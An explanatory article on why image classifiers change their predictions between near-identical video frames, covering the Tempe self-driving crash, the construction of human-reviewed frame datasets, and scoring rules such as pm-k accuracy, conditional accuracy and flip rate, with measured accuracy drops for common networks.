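# Image classifier robustness to small changes between video frames

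## What unstable predictions between video frames are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of what is in it. When it is run on video one frame at a time, its answer often changes between two frames that look the same to a viewer. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) gives an early example with two neighbouring frames of a fox that look alike. The network gave "fox" a score of 27% on one frame and 63% on the other. A system that reports an animal only when the score is above 50% would report the fox in only one of the two frames.

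Unstable predictions between video frames are usually called prediction flicker. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues use the term for models that recognise an object in some frames but fail on similar frames nearby. They show a fox that a model labelled correctly in one frame and called a sheep in a nearby one. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tracked a network's score for the correct class through a video of an otter. The score fell abruptly when the otter barely shifted its posture.

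Cases like these prove that flicker exists but give almost no evidence of how common it is. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) show a network changing its answer between consecutive frames, and they state that they picked the examples by hand. The same network classified 85.5% of its test images correctly.

### Classifiers, scores and training

For each picture, a classifier computes a score for every class on a fixed list, usually scaled so that the scores add up to 100%. The class with the highest score is the top-1 prediction, and top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures on which that prediction is right. The prediction can change even when the scores barely do. If "fox" scores 41% and "dog" 40%, a two-point shift toward "dog" changes the label. Some flicker between frames looks harmless because it comes from small shifts like this,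 but a jump in a class's score from 27% to 63% is a large change in the model's output.

Most of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the 1,000-class training set from its 2012 recognition contest (ILSVRC-2012). The older classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns. These networks stack many layers of filters, so later layers respond to larger parts of the scene. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them at each layer. Designers chose convolution partly because they hoped small movements of an object would not affect the prediction, yet shifting an image by one pixel sometimes changes a network's answer.

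Training often happens in two steps. Pretraining is the first, long round on a big general dataset, and fine-tuning is further training of that model on a new dataset, typically a smaller one for the task at hand. Pretraining improved accuracy considerably when Gu and colleagues trained twelve network designs to sort video frames into 23 classes. The designs reached between 72.5% and 80.4% accuracy without pretraining, and between 83.9% and 88.7% with pretraining on ImageNet. In either step, engineers commonly use data augmentation, which means training the network on altered copies of the pictures (such as random crops or copies with changed colours) under the original labels, so that it learns to ignore the alterations.

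Researchers test what a classifier tolerates by changing the test images and measuring accuracy again. A synthetic shift alters the pixels on purpose, for example by adding blur or noise or by rotating the picture. The extreme case is the adversarial example, an image with a tiny added change that was deliberately searched for to make the model fail. A natural shift uses only unmodified photographs or frames. The step from one video frame to the next is a natural shift, which is much of its appeal as a test. In the 2019 version of their paper, Shankar and colleagues argue that carefully built adversarial changes are unlikely to occur by chance in the world, whereas every video frame has already occurred, so progress on such frames is progress on real data.

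Flicker is a separate problem from adversarial examples, because the pixel changes involved are almost always larger. Gu and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart and measured the largest change in any single pixel value. It averaged 213, whereas work on adversarial examples typically stays below 16. Of the pairs on which a model got the first frame right and the second wrong, fewer than 0.01% fell within that adversarial limit. When a camera moves slightly, the edge of an object can cross a pixel and change it from dark to bright, while a viewer sees the same picture. Calling video frames "near-identical" therefore describes how they look to people, even though some of their pixel values differ widely.

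### Single-image models on video

A single-image classifier processes each video frame separately, so nothing in its design keeps its predictions consistent from one frame to the next. The obvious remedy is a model that looks at several frames at once. Most such models are object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. According to *Robust and efficient post-processing for video object detection* (2020), detectors that combine features from nearby frames are more accurate than still-image detectors but often slow and computationally heavy. This makes them a poor fit for wearable devices, or for robots and monitoring systems that need results in near real time. So engineers keep the single-image model and try to correct its output afterwards.

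The fix is to smooth predictions over time. The method in *Seq-NMS for Video Object Detection* (Han, Khorrami and colleagues, 2016) links detections of the same object across a clip and uses the strong ones to raise the scores of the weak ones. An object that the detector scores highly in most frames is then still detected in the few frames where its score drops. *Looking Fast and Slow* (2019) says that early methods of this kind brought sizeable gains, but that the gains were limited because the underlying detector didn't change.

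Unstable predictions are easiest to deal with offline, when the whole clip is on disk and the prediction for frame 50 can use information from frame 51. A program that classifies video live, such as one in a car, has only past and present frames and must wait for later ones to get more evidence.

How long it waits is a matter of arithmetic, which Lao and Sundaramoorthi (2019), in *Minimum Delay Object Detection from Video*, set out with a tool from statistics called quickest detection. The program keeps a running total $W$ of the evidence that an object has come into view. After each new frame $X_{t+1}$ it updates the total:

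$$W_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; W_t + \log p_1(X_{t+1}) - \log p_0(X_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of the detector's output if the object is present, and $p_0$ is the probability if it is not. The program announces the object once $W$ passes a threshold, which the engineer sets based on how many false alarms are acceptable. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait before the announcement.

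Some made-up numbers show how flicker delays detection in such a scheme. Suppose each good frame favours the object by 4 to 1, and the threshold is 100 to 1. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so the evidence runs 4, 16, 64, 256, and the program announces the object on the fourth frame. If the third frame flickers and counts 4 to 1 against the object, the evidence runs 4, 16, 4, 16, 64, 256, and the announcement comes on the sixth frame. At 30 frames a second, the two-frame delay lasts 67 milliseconds, and a car at 44 miles per hour covers about 1.3 metres in that time. That is tolerable for one bad frame. But the derivation assumes that the detector's errors in different frames are independent once the object's position is known. This is somewhat less plausible when frames are nearly identical, because a mistake can persist for several frames in a row, and the sum of the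 logarithms then falls back towards zero.

Shankar and colleagues write that smoothing is not nearly as effective online, but they do not measure the difference. *Improving Video Object Detection by Seq-Bbox Matching* (Belhassen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces a smoothing method for offline use and adapts part of it to run online. It reports accuracy gains in both settings, with the best balance of speed and accuracy at the time offline but only "competitive" improvements online. This gives some support to Shankar and colleagues' claim but does not establish the size of the gap. Their complaint about delay is better supported. The usual metric for detectors does not capture delay, as *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019) pointed out in proposing a way to measure it directly.

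Engineers are still working on frame-to-frame instability in related tasks. *From Frames to Sequences* (2026) describes a model that estimates depth and surface direction in videos of people. Its training objective includes an extra term to keep the estimates steady between frames.

### The Tempe crash

Shankar and colleagues write that flickering classifications have reportedly led to fatal collisions of autonomous vehicles. They cite one document, report HAR-19/03 of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The report concerns one death. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with a human operator at the wheel, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk.

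The car's software repeatedly changed its label for the pedestrian. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) lists these labels and the paths the software predicted for her. The first label came from radar and the later ones from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
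| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

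The label mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, would probably continue along that lane. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, explains that whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" also had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. As a result, the software treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary.

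The evidence that this was flicker, in the sense of different answers to near-identical pictures, is weak, although it looked like flicker, especially during the 1.1 seconds when the label went back and forth. The software fused camera, radar and lidar data, but the NTSB attributed every label in its timeline to radar or lidar. In the car's camera recordings, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, after the label had stopped going back and forth. (The investigators warn that the dash-camera footage makes the road look darker than it was.) The scene was also changing, since the car was traveling at nearly 45 miles per hour and closed about 70 feet during those 1.1 seconds. Successive laser scans may well have been nearly alike, but nobody in the investigation compared them, so the record cannot establish that near-identical inputs produced the different labels.

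A steady label would not have been enough by itself. At 3.9 seconds, at moments between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, and again at 2.5 seconds, the software kept a label long enough to use some position history, but each time it wrongly predicted that the object would travel along the left lane. It was not programmed to assume that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted the crossing from her movement only if it had continually labelled her a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label.

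Other faults had nothing to do with labels. The NTSB says the probable cause was that the operator was not watching the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had designed to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. In simulations by Volvo, the car's maker, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

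Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes. The company replayed the crash data through a revised version and reported that this version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The revised version also contained many other changes, so the replay cannot separate the effect of the relabelling from theirs. The Tempe crash is good evidence that unstable labels can do harm when downstream software treats each new label as a new object, but poor evidence that an image classifier has killed anyone by changing its predictions between similar-looking frames.

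The case for studying flicker has to rest on two measurements. The first is how often a classifier that is right on one frame is wrong on another that people judge to look the same. This requires sets of frames that people have compared by eye, and a strict score such as pm-k accuracy, which counts a frame as correct only if the classifier is right on it and on every similar frame up to k frames before or after it.

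The other question is whether any training method makes such failures rarer than its gain in ordinary accuracy would explain. One of many candidates is stability training, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, which penalises a network for changing its output when noise is added to the picture. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes overall will usually make fewer on neighbouring frames too, so almost any method that raises accuracy will seem to fix flicker unless it is compared with ordinary models that are just as accurate.

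## How sets of near-identical frames are built and scored

Measuring flicker requires deciding which frames count as looking the same and how to combine a classifier's mistakes on them into a score. In 2019 two teams made these choices differently, partly on the same videos. Shankar and colleagues found a much bigger problem than the other team did, and attributed most of the difference to how each team computed its score.

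### Frames chosen by time alone

Gu and colleagues selected similar frames by how close together they were in time. They used YouTube-BoundingBoxes (also written Youtube-BB or YTBB), a public collection of about 380,000 video segments, each 15 to 20 seconds long, showing objects in natural, unedited settings. They divided the videos into continuous shots of a single object and drew 56,209 anchor frames at random from separate shots. For each anchor, they took the five frames before it and the five after it at 15 frames a second, so the farthest frames are a third of a second from the anchor.

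The anchors also served as ordinary training and test images. Pretrained ImageNet networks lost 27% accuracy on average when the team ran them on these videos without further training. The effect of small changes is hard to measure in a network that struggles with the footage in general, so the team trained each network on anchors from one group of videos and tested it on another group. The team did not use neighbour frames for training.

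Their score is conditional accuracy. If $x$ is an anchor with correct label $y$, $f$ is the classifier and $d(x)$ is a neighbour at a given distance in time, the score is

$$R_d(f) = P\big(f(d(x)) = y \;\big|\; f(x) = y\big)$$

The score is the classifier's accuracy on the neighbours of the anchors it classified correctly. Gu and colleagues computed this accuracy at each of the five distances and averaged the results.

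Conditional accuracy reflects changes between frames that a simpler measure, the difference between accuracy on anchors and accuracy on neighbours, can miss. Neighbours come from the same footage and are no harder to classify, so that difference would be close to zero however often the classifier's answer changed. Suppose it is right on 80 of 100 anchors, and on the next frame it gets ten of those 80 wrong and ten of the other 20 right. Accuracy is 80% on both frames, so the difference is zero, although the answer changed between right and wrong in 20 of the 100 pairs. Conditional accuracy is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.

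Nobody reviewed these frames by eye, which leaves two problems. First, the camera can swing round or the object can turn away within a third of a second, so if a classifier then changes its answer, the change may not be a mistake. Second, Youtube-BB gives each labelled frame a single label, even if objects from several of the dataset's classes are in view. If a frame shows a dog and a cat but is labelled only "dog", a classifier that switches from "dog" to "cat" is marked wrong even though the frame does show a cat.

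### Frames that people compared

Shankar and colleagues dealt with both problems by having people look at every frame. They released two sets in 2019 and published the final version of their paper in 2021. ImageNet-Vid-Robust comes from ImageNet-Vid, a collection of videos that researchers use to train object detectors. YTBB-Robust comes from Youtube-BB and reuses some of the anchors that Gu and colleagues had drawn.

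Each set began with one random anchor frame from a video, plus the ten frames before it and the ten after, or fewer if the anchor was near the start or end of the clip. Taking only one anchor per video prevents a long video from counting several times. The window is a fixed number of frames, but Shankar and colleagues report that ImageNet-Vid's frame rates range from 9 to 59 frames per second, so ten frames cover 1.1 seconds at the lowest rate and 0.17 seconds at the highest. At the median rate of 29, they cover about a third of a second, the same time span as in the earlier set but with twice as many frames.

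The next step was to match the classifiers' labels to the videos' labels. Most ready-made classifiers choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of them narrow, while the videos have broad labels such as "dog". WordNet, a database of English words, files each noun under more general ones, and every video class except Youtube-BB's "skateboard" sits above at least one ImageNet class in that hierarchy. The 30 classes of ImageNet-Vid cover 293 ImageNet classes, and the 22 that Shankar and colleagues count in Youtube-BB cover 229. An answer of "beagle" counts as "dog", so the scores don't reflect some changes a viewer would notice, such as a switch from "beagle" to "basset hound" between frames.

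Four expert annotators then checked the labels and added missing ones to the Youtube-BB anchors. This changed the labels of 834 of the 2,030 anchors kept after review (41%). They copied the new labels to the neighbouring frames and verified them there in the next step. ImageNet-Vid did not need this because it already labels all its classes in every frame. When a frame has several labels, predicting any of them counts as correct, so a classifier that alternates between "dog" and "cat" is right throughout if every frame contains both. These anchors are a subset of the earlier study's, so many of that study's test frames probably lacked labels too.

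The annotators' main task was to compare an anchor frame with one of its neighbours and judge whether the label was right for both and whether the two looked similar. Shankar and colleagues showed them the 71,660 pairs one at a time because they feared that showing whole clips or groups of frames would lead to change blindness, people's tendency to miss large changes in what they are looking at.

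Annotators marked a pair as dissimilar if there was significant motion between the frames or a significant change in background or blur. They had to name the reason, with "other" as an option. They also rejected a pair if a distinctive feature of the object, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one of the frames, and they could mark a pair "unsure". All four annotators then reviewed together every pair that someone had marked as dissimilar, mislabelled or unsure. They kept a frame only if a strict majority called it similar.

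This procedure checks rejections more carefully than acceptances. The joint review covered the pairs that an annotator had flagged, so a pair that one person wrongly passed as similar stayed in the set. A few such mistakes matter more here than in most datasets because the score depends on the worst frame in each group.

| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors reviewed | 1,314 | 2,467 |
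| Anchors kept | 1,109 (84%) | 2,030 (82%) |
| Pairs reviewed | 26,029 | 45,631 |
| Pairs kept | 21,070 (81%) | 36,827 (81%) |
| Neighbours per reviewed anchor | 19.8 | 18.5 |
| Neighbours per kept anchor | 19.0 | 18.1 |

The last two rows are calculated by dividing figures from the other rows. Anchors that survived the review lost less than one neighbour each on average, so most of the rejected pairs must have been removed along with their anchors, in videos where the object was blurred, mislabelled or moving fast. The review therefore mainly removed bad videos and took few frames out of good ones, which fits its modest effect on the measured drops (one to two points for the one network that the team checked). The published total of 57,897 images is the number of accepted pairs and appears to leave out the 3,139 anchors.

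Using a network to measure similarity would tend to remove the pairs whose frames networks treat as different, which are the failures the sets are meant to catch. Human review avoided this problem, but it was slow, and a network could have sorted the pairs in minutes.

### The pm-k score

For each anchor, pm-k accuracy looks at the frame on which the classifier does worst. Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be the anchors, $y_i$ the correct label of $a_i$, and $\mathcal{N}_k(a_i)$ the similar frames within $k$ frames of it. Write $c_i(b) = 1$ if the classifier labels frame $b$ as $y_i$, and $c_i(b) = 0$ if it gives another answer. The score is the average of each group's lowest value:

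$$\text{pm-}k\text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{b \in \mathcal{N}_k(a_i)} c_i(b)$$

A classifier that is right on 19 of an anchor's 20 frames gets no credit for that anchor, the same as one that is wrong on all 20.

The paper does not specify whether the anchor belongs to its own group. The sensible reading is that it does, because otherwise pm-0 would be a score over no frames. This reading also makes the drop easy to interpret as the share of anchors that the classifier gets right while misclassifying at least one similar neighbour.

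Shankar and colleagues point out that this closely resembles the usual test for adversarial examples. Replacing $\mathcal{N}_k(a_i)$ with the set of all images within a fixed pixel distance of the anchor turns the formula into the standard definition of worst-case adversarial accuracy. That set is too large to check in full, so an adversarial test has to search for failures and may miss some. Twenty video frames can all be checked with twenty runs of the classifier, so the pm-10 score is exact. But twenty frames cover few of the small changes that could have happened, so a perfect score wouldn't guarantee correct predictions for the same scene filmed from one step to the left.

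Pm-10 accuracy scores each classifier on its own worst frames, so two classifiers with equal accuracy may have failed on entirely different pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) kept this rule when they used both sets to compare 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call the change from the anchors to each model's worst neighbours a consistency shift.

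Shankar and colleagues also tested every model on one fixed set of hard frames. For each anchor, they chose the neighbour that the largest number of their models got wrong. Accuracy still fell substantially, but less than under the main rule. It could not have fallen more, because the main rule scores each model on its own worst frame, which is at least as hard for that model as the shared frame.

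A fixed set tests all models on the same pictures, but it also ties the test to the models used to select them, and newer models may fail on other pictures. ImageNet-A, a collection of web photographs, shows how much this selection can distort results. It contains only pictures that ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that scores on it are close to chance for models less accurate than ResNet-50, then rise very steeply for more accurate ones. Scoring each model on its own worst frame avoids this bias.

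Shankar and colleagues applied the same rule to object detectors, using a different measure of accuracy. Average precision summarises, for one class, what share of a detector's boxes are correct as it finds more of the objects present. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The mean over classes is mean average precision, or mAP. The pm-k version replaces each anchor with the nearby frame that has the lowest average precision, taken over the classes in that frame, and then computes mAP on the replacements. They did this only for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, because Youtube-BB has boxes for just one frame per second.

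An older measure for detectors, from *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016), follows each object through the whole video. It scores whether the detector loses the object partway, and how much the box's position, size and proportions jitter around the true box. This is closer to what a viewer would call flicker than the pm-k version, which scores only the worst frame and so can't distinguish one bad frame from a box that shakes constantly.

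### How the same errors give different scores

Conditional accuracy and pm-k accuracy can give very different scores for the same number of mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets the anchor frame right in each of ten videos, each anchor has 20 similar neighbours, and the classifier is wrong on 20 of those 200 neighbours.

If all 20 mistakes are in one video, conditional accuracy is 180 out of 200, or 90%. The other nine videos have no errors, so pm-10 accuracy is also 90%. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly, two to a video, conditional accuracy is still 90%, but pm-10 accuracy is zero because every video contains an error.

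Gu and colleagues score each distance from the anchor separately, so the spread-out mistakes have to fall at different positions for the comparison to be fair. For example, the classifier could misclassify the frames ten and nine before the anchor in the first video, eight and seven before it in the second, and so on up to nine and ten after it in the last. At each position, the classifier is then wrong on one video in ten, just as when one video held all the mistakes, so conditional accuracy is 90% at every distance in both cases. Shankar and colleagues make the same point with a drawing of two example videos.

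Neither number is the true amount of flicker. Someone who classifies one random frame from each of a million clips cares about the average, so the two cases are equally bad for them. But a program that acts on every frame of a live feed would hit an error in every clip if the mistakes were spread out.

A worst-of-20 rule also turns small error rates into big drops. Suppose that a classifier which is right on the anchor has a 3% chance of error on each neighbour, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all 20 right is

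$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

So pm-10 accuracy would be little more than half of anchor accuracy. The 3% is a realistic starting figure because the best classifiers in Gu and colleagues' study lost about that much on frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

The sum also runs backwards. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scores 67.5% on the anchors of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 52.5% under pm-10. If its errors were independent, the error rate per neighbour would be

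$$1 - \left(\frac{52.5}{67.5}\right)^{1/20} \approx 0.0125$$

That is one mistake in every 80 neighbouring frames, which sounds a good deal milder than a fall of 15 percentage points.

The errors are surely not independent, however. Neighbouring frames resemble one another as well as the anchor, so a mistake on one makes a mistake on the next more likely. Of the groups whose anchor this ResNet-50 gets right, it misses at least one frame in about 22%. From the two accuracies alone, it could be wrong on anywhere from about 1.1% of the neighbours, if it misses one frame in each of those groups, to 22%, if it misses all 20. The pm-10 score is the same either way, so it helps to see conditional accuracy next to it. Shankar and colleagues plot both for representative models.

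The score also depends on the number of frames in a group. With ten neighbours instead of 20, the classifier with independent 3% errors would classify every neighbour correctly in 74% of groups instead of 54%. Scores are therefore not comparable between pm-5 and pm-10, or between datasets whose groups differ in size. Anchors near the edge of a clip are slightly easier because they have fewer neighbours.

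### Where these scores mislead

The most obvious weakness of pm-k is that it mixes correctness with consistency. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything gets every frame right in the dog groups and every frame wrong in the others. Its pm-0 and pm-10 accuracies are therefore equal, and its drop is zero despite its terrible accuracy. A drop means little without the accuracy it starts from. A weak classifier also has less room to drop, since one that is right on 40% of anchors can lose at most 40 points.

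Changes from one wrong label to another don't affect the score either. If a classifier labels a fox a sheep, then a cow, then a sheep again, that anchor already counts as an error after the first mistake, and the later changes make no further difference.

The drop in accuracy can also mislead when comparing two sensible models. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% when the test pictures change and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They would reasonably call the first more robust, even though the second is still slightly more accurate on the changed pictures. Ranking by pm-10 accuracy alone would put the second model ahead.

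Conditional accuracy discards the anchors that a model got wrong, but this only partly corrects for differences in accuracy between models. Taori and colleagues argue that a more accurate model will still tend to do better on the neighbours of the remaining anchors. This seems right, since a weak model is more likely to have got an anchor right by a narrow margin. They therefore compare each model with equally accurate ordinary models and call any advantage over them effective robustness.

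The size of the sets limits how precisely accuracy can be measured. Shankar and colleagues give 95% intervals of about 3 points either way for accuracies on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and about 2 points on YTBB-Robust. (An appendix to the 2019 version prints wider intervals for YTBB-Robust, but the narrower ones fit its 2,030 anchors.) These intervals apply to each accuracy separately. The drop comes from comparing two results on the same anchors, and its uncertainty is somewhat smaller. A drop of 15.0 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust corresponds to about 166 of the 1,109 anchors, and the usual formula for a proportion gives an interval of roughly 2 points either way. That is enough to establish that a drop exists, but not to rank two training methods whose drops differ by one point, or about eleven anchors.

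Scores for single classes are shakier still. YTBB-Robust contains four zebra anchors, so one bad frame moves the zebra score by 25 points.

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

A score can also ignore the correct label and count how often the classifier's answer changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) did this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, using artificial sequences instead of video. Their dataset, ImageNet-P, turns each ImageNet validation photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames in which the picture changes very slightly.

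The sequences use ten kinds of change: two kinds of noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, sideways movement, rotation, tilt and scale. In eight of them, each frame slightly alters the one before, so the change builds up as it would in a film. In a sideways sequence, for example, the picture moves one pixel per frame. In the two noise sequences, however, every frame after the first is the original photograph with new faint noise added.

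Take $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, which gives $m(n-1)$ steps from one frame to the next. Let $D_i$ be the number of steps in sequence $i$ at which the top answer of classifier $f$ changes. The flip probability for one kind of change $p$ is the share of all steps that bring a new answer:

$$\mathrm{FP}_p^f = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_m}{m(n-1)}$$

For noise, where consecutive frames have no special connection, $D_i$ instead counts the frames on which the classifier's answer differs from its answer on the clean first frame.

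Some kinds of change are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the flip probability of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that serves as their baseline:

$$\mathrm{FR}_p^f = \frac{\mathrm{FP}_p^f}{\mathrm{FP}_p^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

This is the flip rate, and its average over the ten kinds of change is the mean flip rate. ResNet-50 has a mean flip rate of 58.0%, which means that it changes its answer a little over half as often as AlexNet does, with every kind of change weighted equally. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability makes results for snow and rotation comparable, but the resulting rate doesn't show how often a classifier changes its answer in absolute terms, which can be high. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changes its top answer at 15.6% of the steps in the scale sequences, or between four and five times over 30 frames.

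A companion measure covers the five highest-ranked answers rather than just the first. It adds up how far those answers move in the ranking from one frame to the next. Once an answer drops out of the top five, falling further adds nothing to the total. This suits programs that show users a short list of suggestions.

Flip rate needs no label, so it separates consistency from correctness much more cleanly than pm-k does. It counts the changes when a classifier labels the fox a sheep, then a cow, then a sheep again. But it also gives a perfect score to a classifier that labels the fox a sheep in all 30 frames, or one that answers "dog" to everything, so flip rate, like the drop, needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

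The scores also differ in how they treat the length of a mistake. Suppose one classifier is right for the first ten frames of a 20-frame clip and wrong for the last ten, while another is wrong on a single frame in the middle. The first classifier flips once and the second flips twice, because it changes its answer and then changes it back. Conditional accuracy counts wrong frames, so the first classifier does ten times worse on it. Both classifiers fail under pm-k if the window covers the whole clip.

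With artificial sequences, researchers know exactly what changed between two frames, nobody has to check 71,660 pairs by eye, and the supply is limited only by computing time. But each sequence contains one deliberate kind of change, whereas when an animal turns its head while the camera drifts, pose, lighting and background all change together. Developers might also train on the test's own alterations, since anyone can generate more of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and ask researchers to disclose it, but they allow ordinary random cropping, which overlaps with the sideways sequences.

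### Related designs since 2020

Later work has varied the kind of change between pictures and the task the model performs on them. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) covers near-identical phone photographs. In one demonstration, the researchers photographed a water bottle twice within a couple of seconds, using software to trigger the phone so that nobody touched or moved it. The two photographs look the same, but their random sensor noise differs, and a model can make different predictions for two such photographs.

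Its score counts a prediction as unstable if the model is right in at least one setting (on one phone, say) and clearly wrong in at least one other. This is similar to the pm-k drop, but it has the advantage of not using an anchor picture, so it does not matter which picture the model got right. On video, the score would also count a classifier that misclassifies the anchor and recognises the object a frame later, a case that does not add to the pm-k drop.

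*Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (2022) tests models that name the action in a video clip, rather than single-image classifiers. Most of the changes it applies are synthetic and fall into five groups: noise, blur, digital effects such as compression, camera motion, and changes to the order or timing of frames. The last group, which has no equivalent in tests of still images, includes reversing, shuffling and freezing the frames, all of which leave the content of each frame intact.

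*Instant Video Models* (2025) returns to the original problem, that networks built for still images give unstable output on video. It bases its definitions on Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption measures and focuses on naturally occurring corruptions rather than worst-case adversarial ones.

*What's the Catch?* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text. The model receives a series of frames from a scene and has to say whether two consecutive frames were swapped or, in another task, which two. In parallel tasks, one frame is replaced with random noise, and the model has to detect or locate it. None of these tasks requires the model to name the object in a frame, so a model could do well on all of them and still change its label often between near-identical frames.

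## How much accuracy classifiers lose across near-identical frames

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers lose a lot of accuracy when each is scored on its worst frame near every anchor frame. ResNet-50 drops by 15.0 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and by 13.2 points on YTBB-Robust, from 57.0% to 43.8%. Across all their models, including some with special training, Shankar and colleagues report median drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 points on YTBB-Robust.

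*A Systematic Framework for Natural Perturbations from Videos* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of their paper, has the fullest list of results, with accuracies for 45 networks on the first set and 60 on the second. The six networks below were trained only on ImageNet. They range from AlexNet to NASNet-Large, a much later network whose layers were designed by an automated search.

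| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: anchor | pm-10 | Drop | YTBB-Robust: anchor | pm-10 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.4% | 32.0% | 17.4 | 45.3% | 30.5% | 14.8 |
| VGG-16 | 61.4% | 43.1% | 18.3 | 55.4% | 40.1% | 15.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 61.9% | 41.5% | 20.4 | 54.4% | 38.1% | 16.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 72.8% | 57.0% | 15.8 | 60.8% | 46.5% | 14.3 |
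| NASNet-Large | 77.6% | 62.1% | 15.5 | 64.9% | 51.4% | 13.5 |

Networks that are more accurate on anchor frames are also more accurate on their worst frames, but the drop between the two is almost as large. NASNet-Large beats AlexNet by 28.2 points on the anchors of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and by 30.1 points under pm-10, so its drop is only 1.9 points smaller. In Taori and colleagues' larger collection of models, worst-frame accuracy also rises with anchor accuracy but stays well below it.

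The drop in accuracy hides some progress, though. AlexNet fails on at least one similar frame for 35% of the anchors it classifies correctly, compared with 20% for NASNet-Large. These percentages are a better guide than the drop to whether a correct answer will hold for the next third of a second, and by that measure the newer network, NASNet-Large, is clearly steadier.

The headline medians understate how much accuracy ordinary networks lose. Among the networks in the 2019 list that trained only on unaltered ImageNet photographs, the median drop is 17.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust (32 networks) and about 15 on YTBB-Robust (43 networks). None of them loses less than 13.2 points on either set. Of all 60 networks tested on YTBB-Robust, only two lose less than 10 points, and both had further training on Youtube-BB frames. The final paper's median of 10 may be lower because its 47 classifiers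 are a different mix, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy an off-the-shelf ImageNet model loses.

ResNet-50, the usual example, also loses slightly less accuracy than is typical. Its drop is the smallest of the 43 on YTBB-Robust and the second smallest of the 32 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The final paper gives 15.0 and 13.2 points as the median drops of ImageNet-trained models, but these are ResNet-50's drops and do not match the medians of the earlier list.

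All these networks date from before 2020. The 2021 paper added CLIP, a model trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. CLIP's accuracy dropped by 6.1 and 6.7 points.

### Why another team measured a loss of 3%

Gu and colleagues' 3% is the typical loss on a single neighbouring frame, whereas pm-10 reflects the worst result among up to 20 neighbouring frames. If a classifier fails 0.13 seconds after the anchor frame but recovers by 0.2 seconds, the failure doesn't lower its conditional accuracy at 0.2 seconds.

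Conditional accuracy also leaves out the anchors that the classifier got wrong, so the gap between the two studies is larger than it looks. ResNet-50 lost 13.2 points on YTBB-Robust, measured over all anchors. It got 57.0% of the anchors right, so its loss by Gu and colleagues' measure is 23%, nearly eight times the 3% they report.

Some of that gap comes from training. Gu and colleagues trained their networks on Youtube-BB frames, while an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 was not trained on such footage. When Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the same training frames, it scored 91.4% on the anchors and 82.0% under pm-10, a loss of 10% of its correct anchors. Training on the footage therefore accounts for the drop in loss from 23% to 10%, a factor of a little over two. Scoring on one neighbouring frame instead of the worst of 20 accounts for the drop from 10% to 3%, a factor of a little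 over three. This split is rough because the two studies used different neighbouring frames, but it supports Shankar and colleagues' claim that the choice of score matters most.

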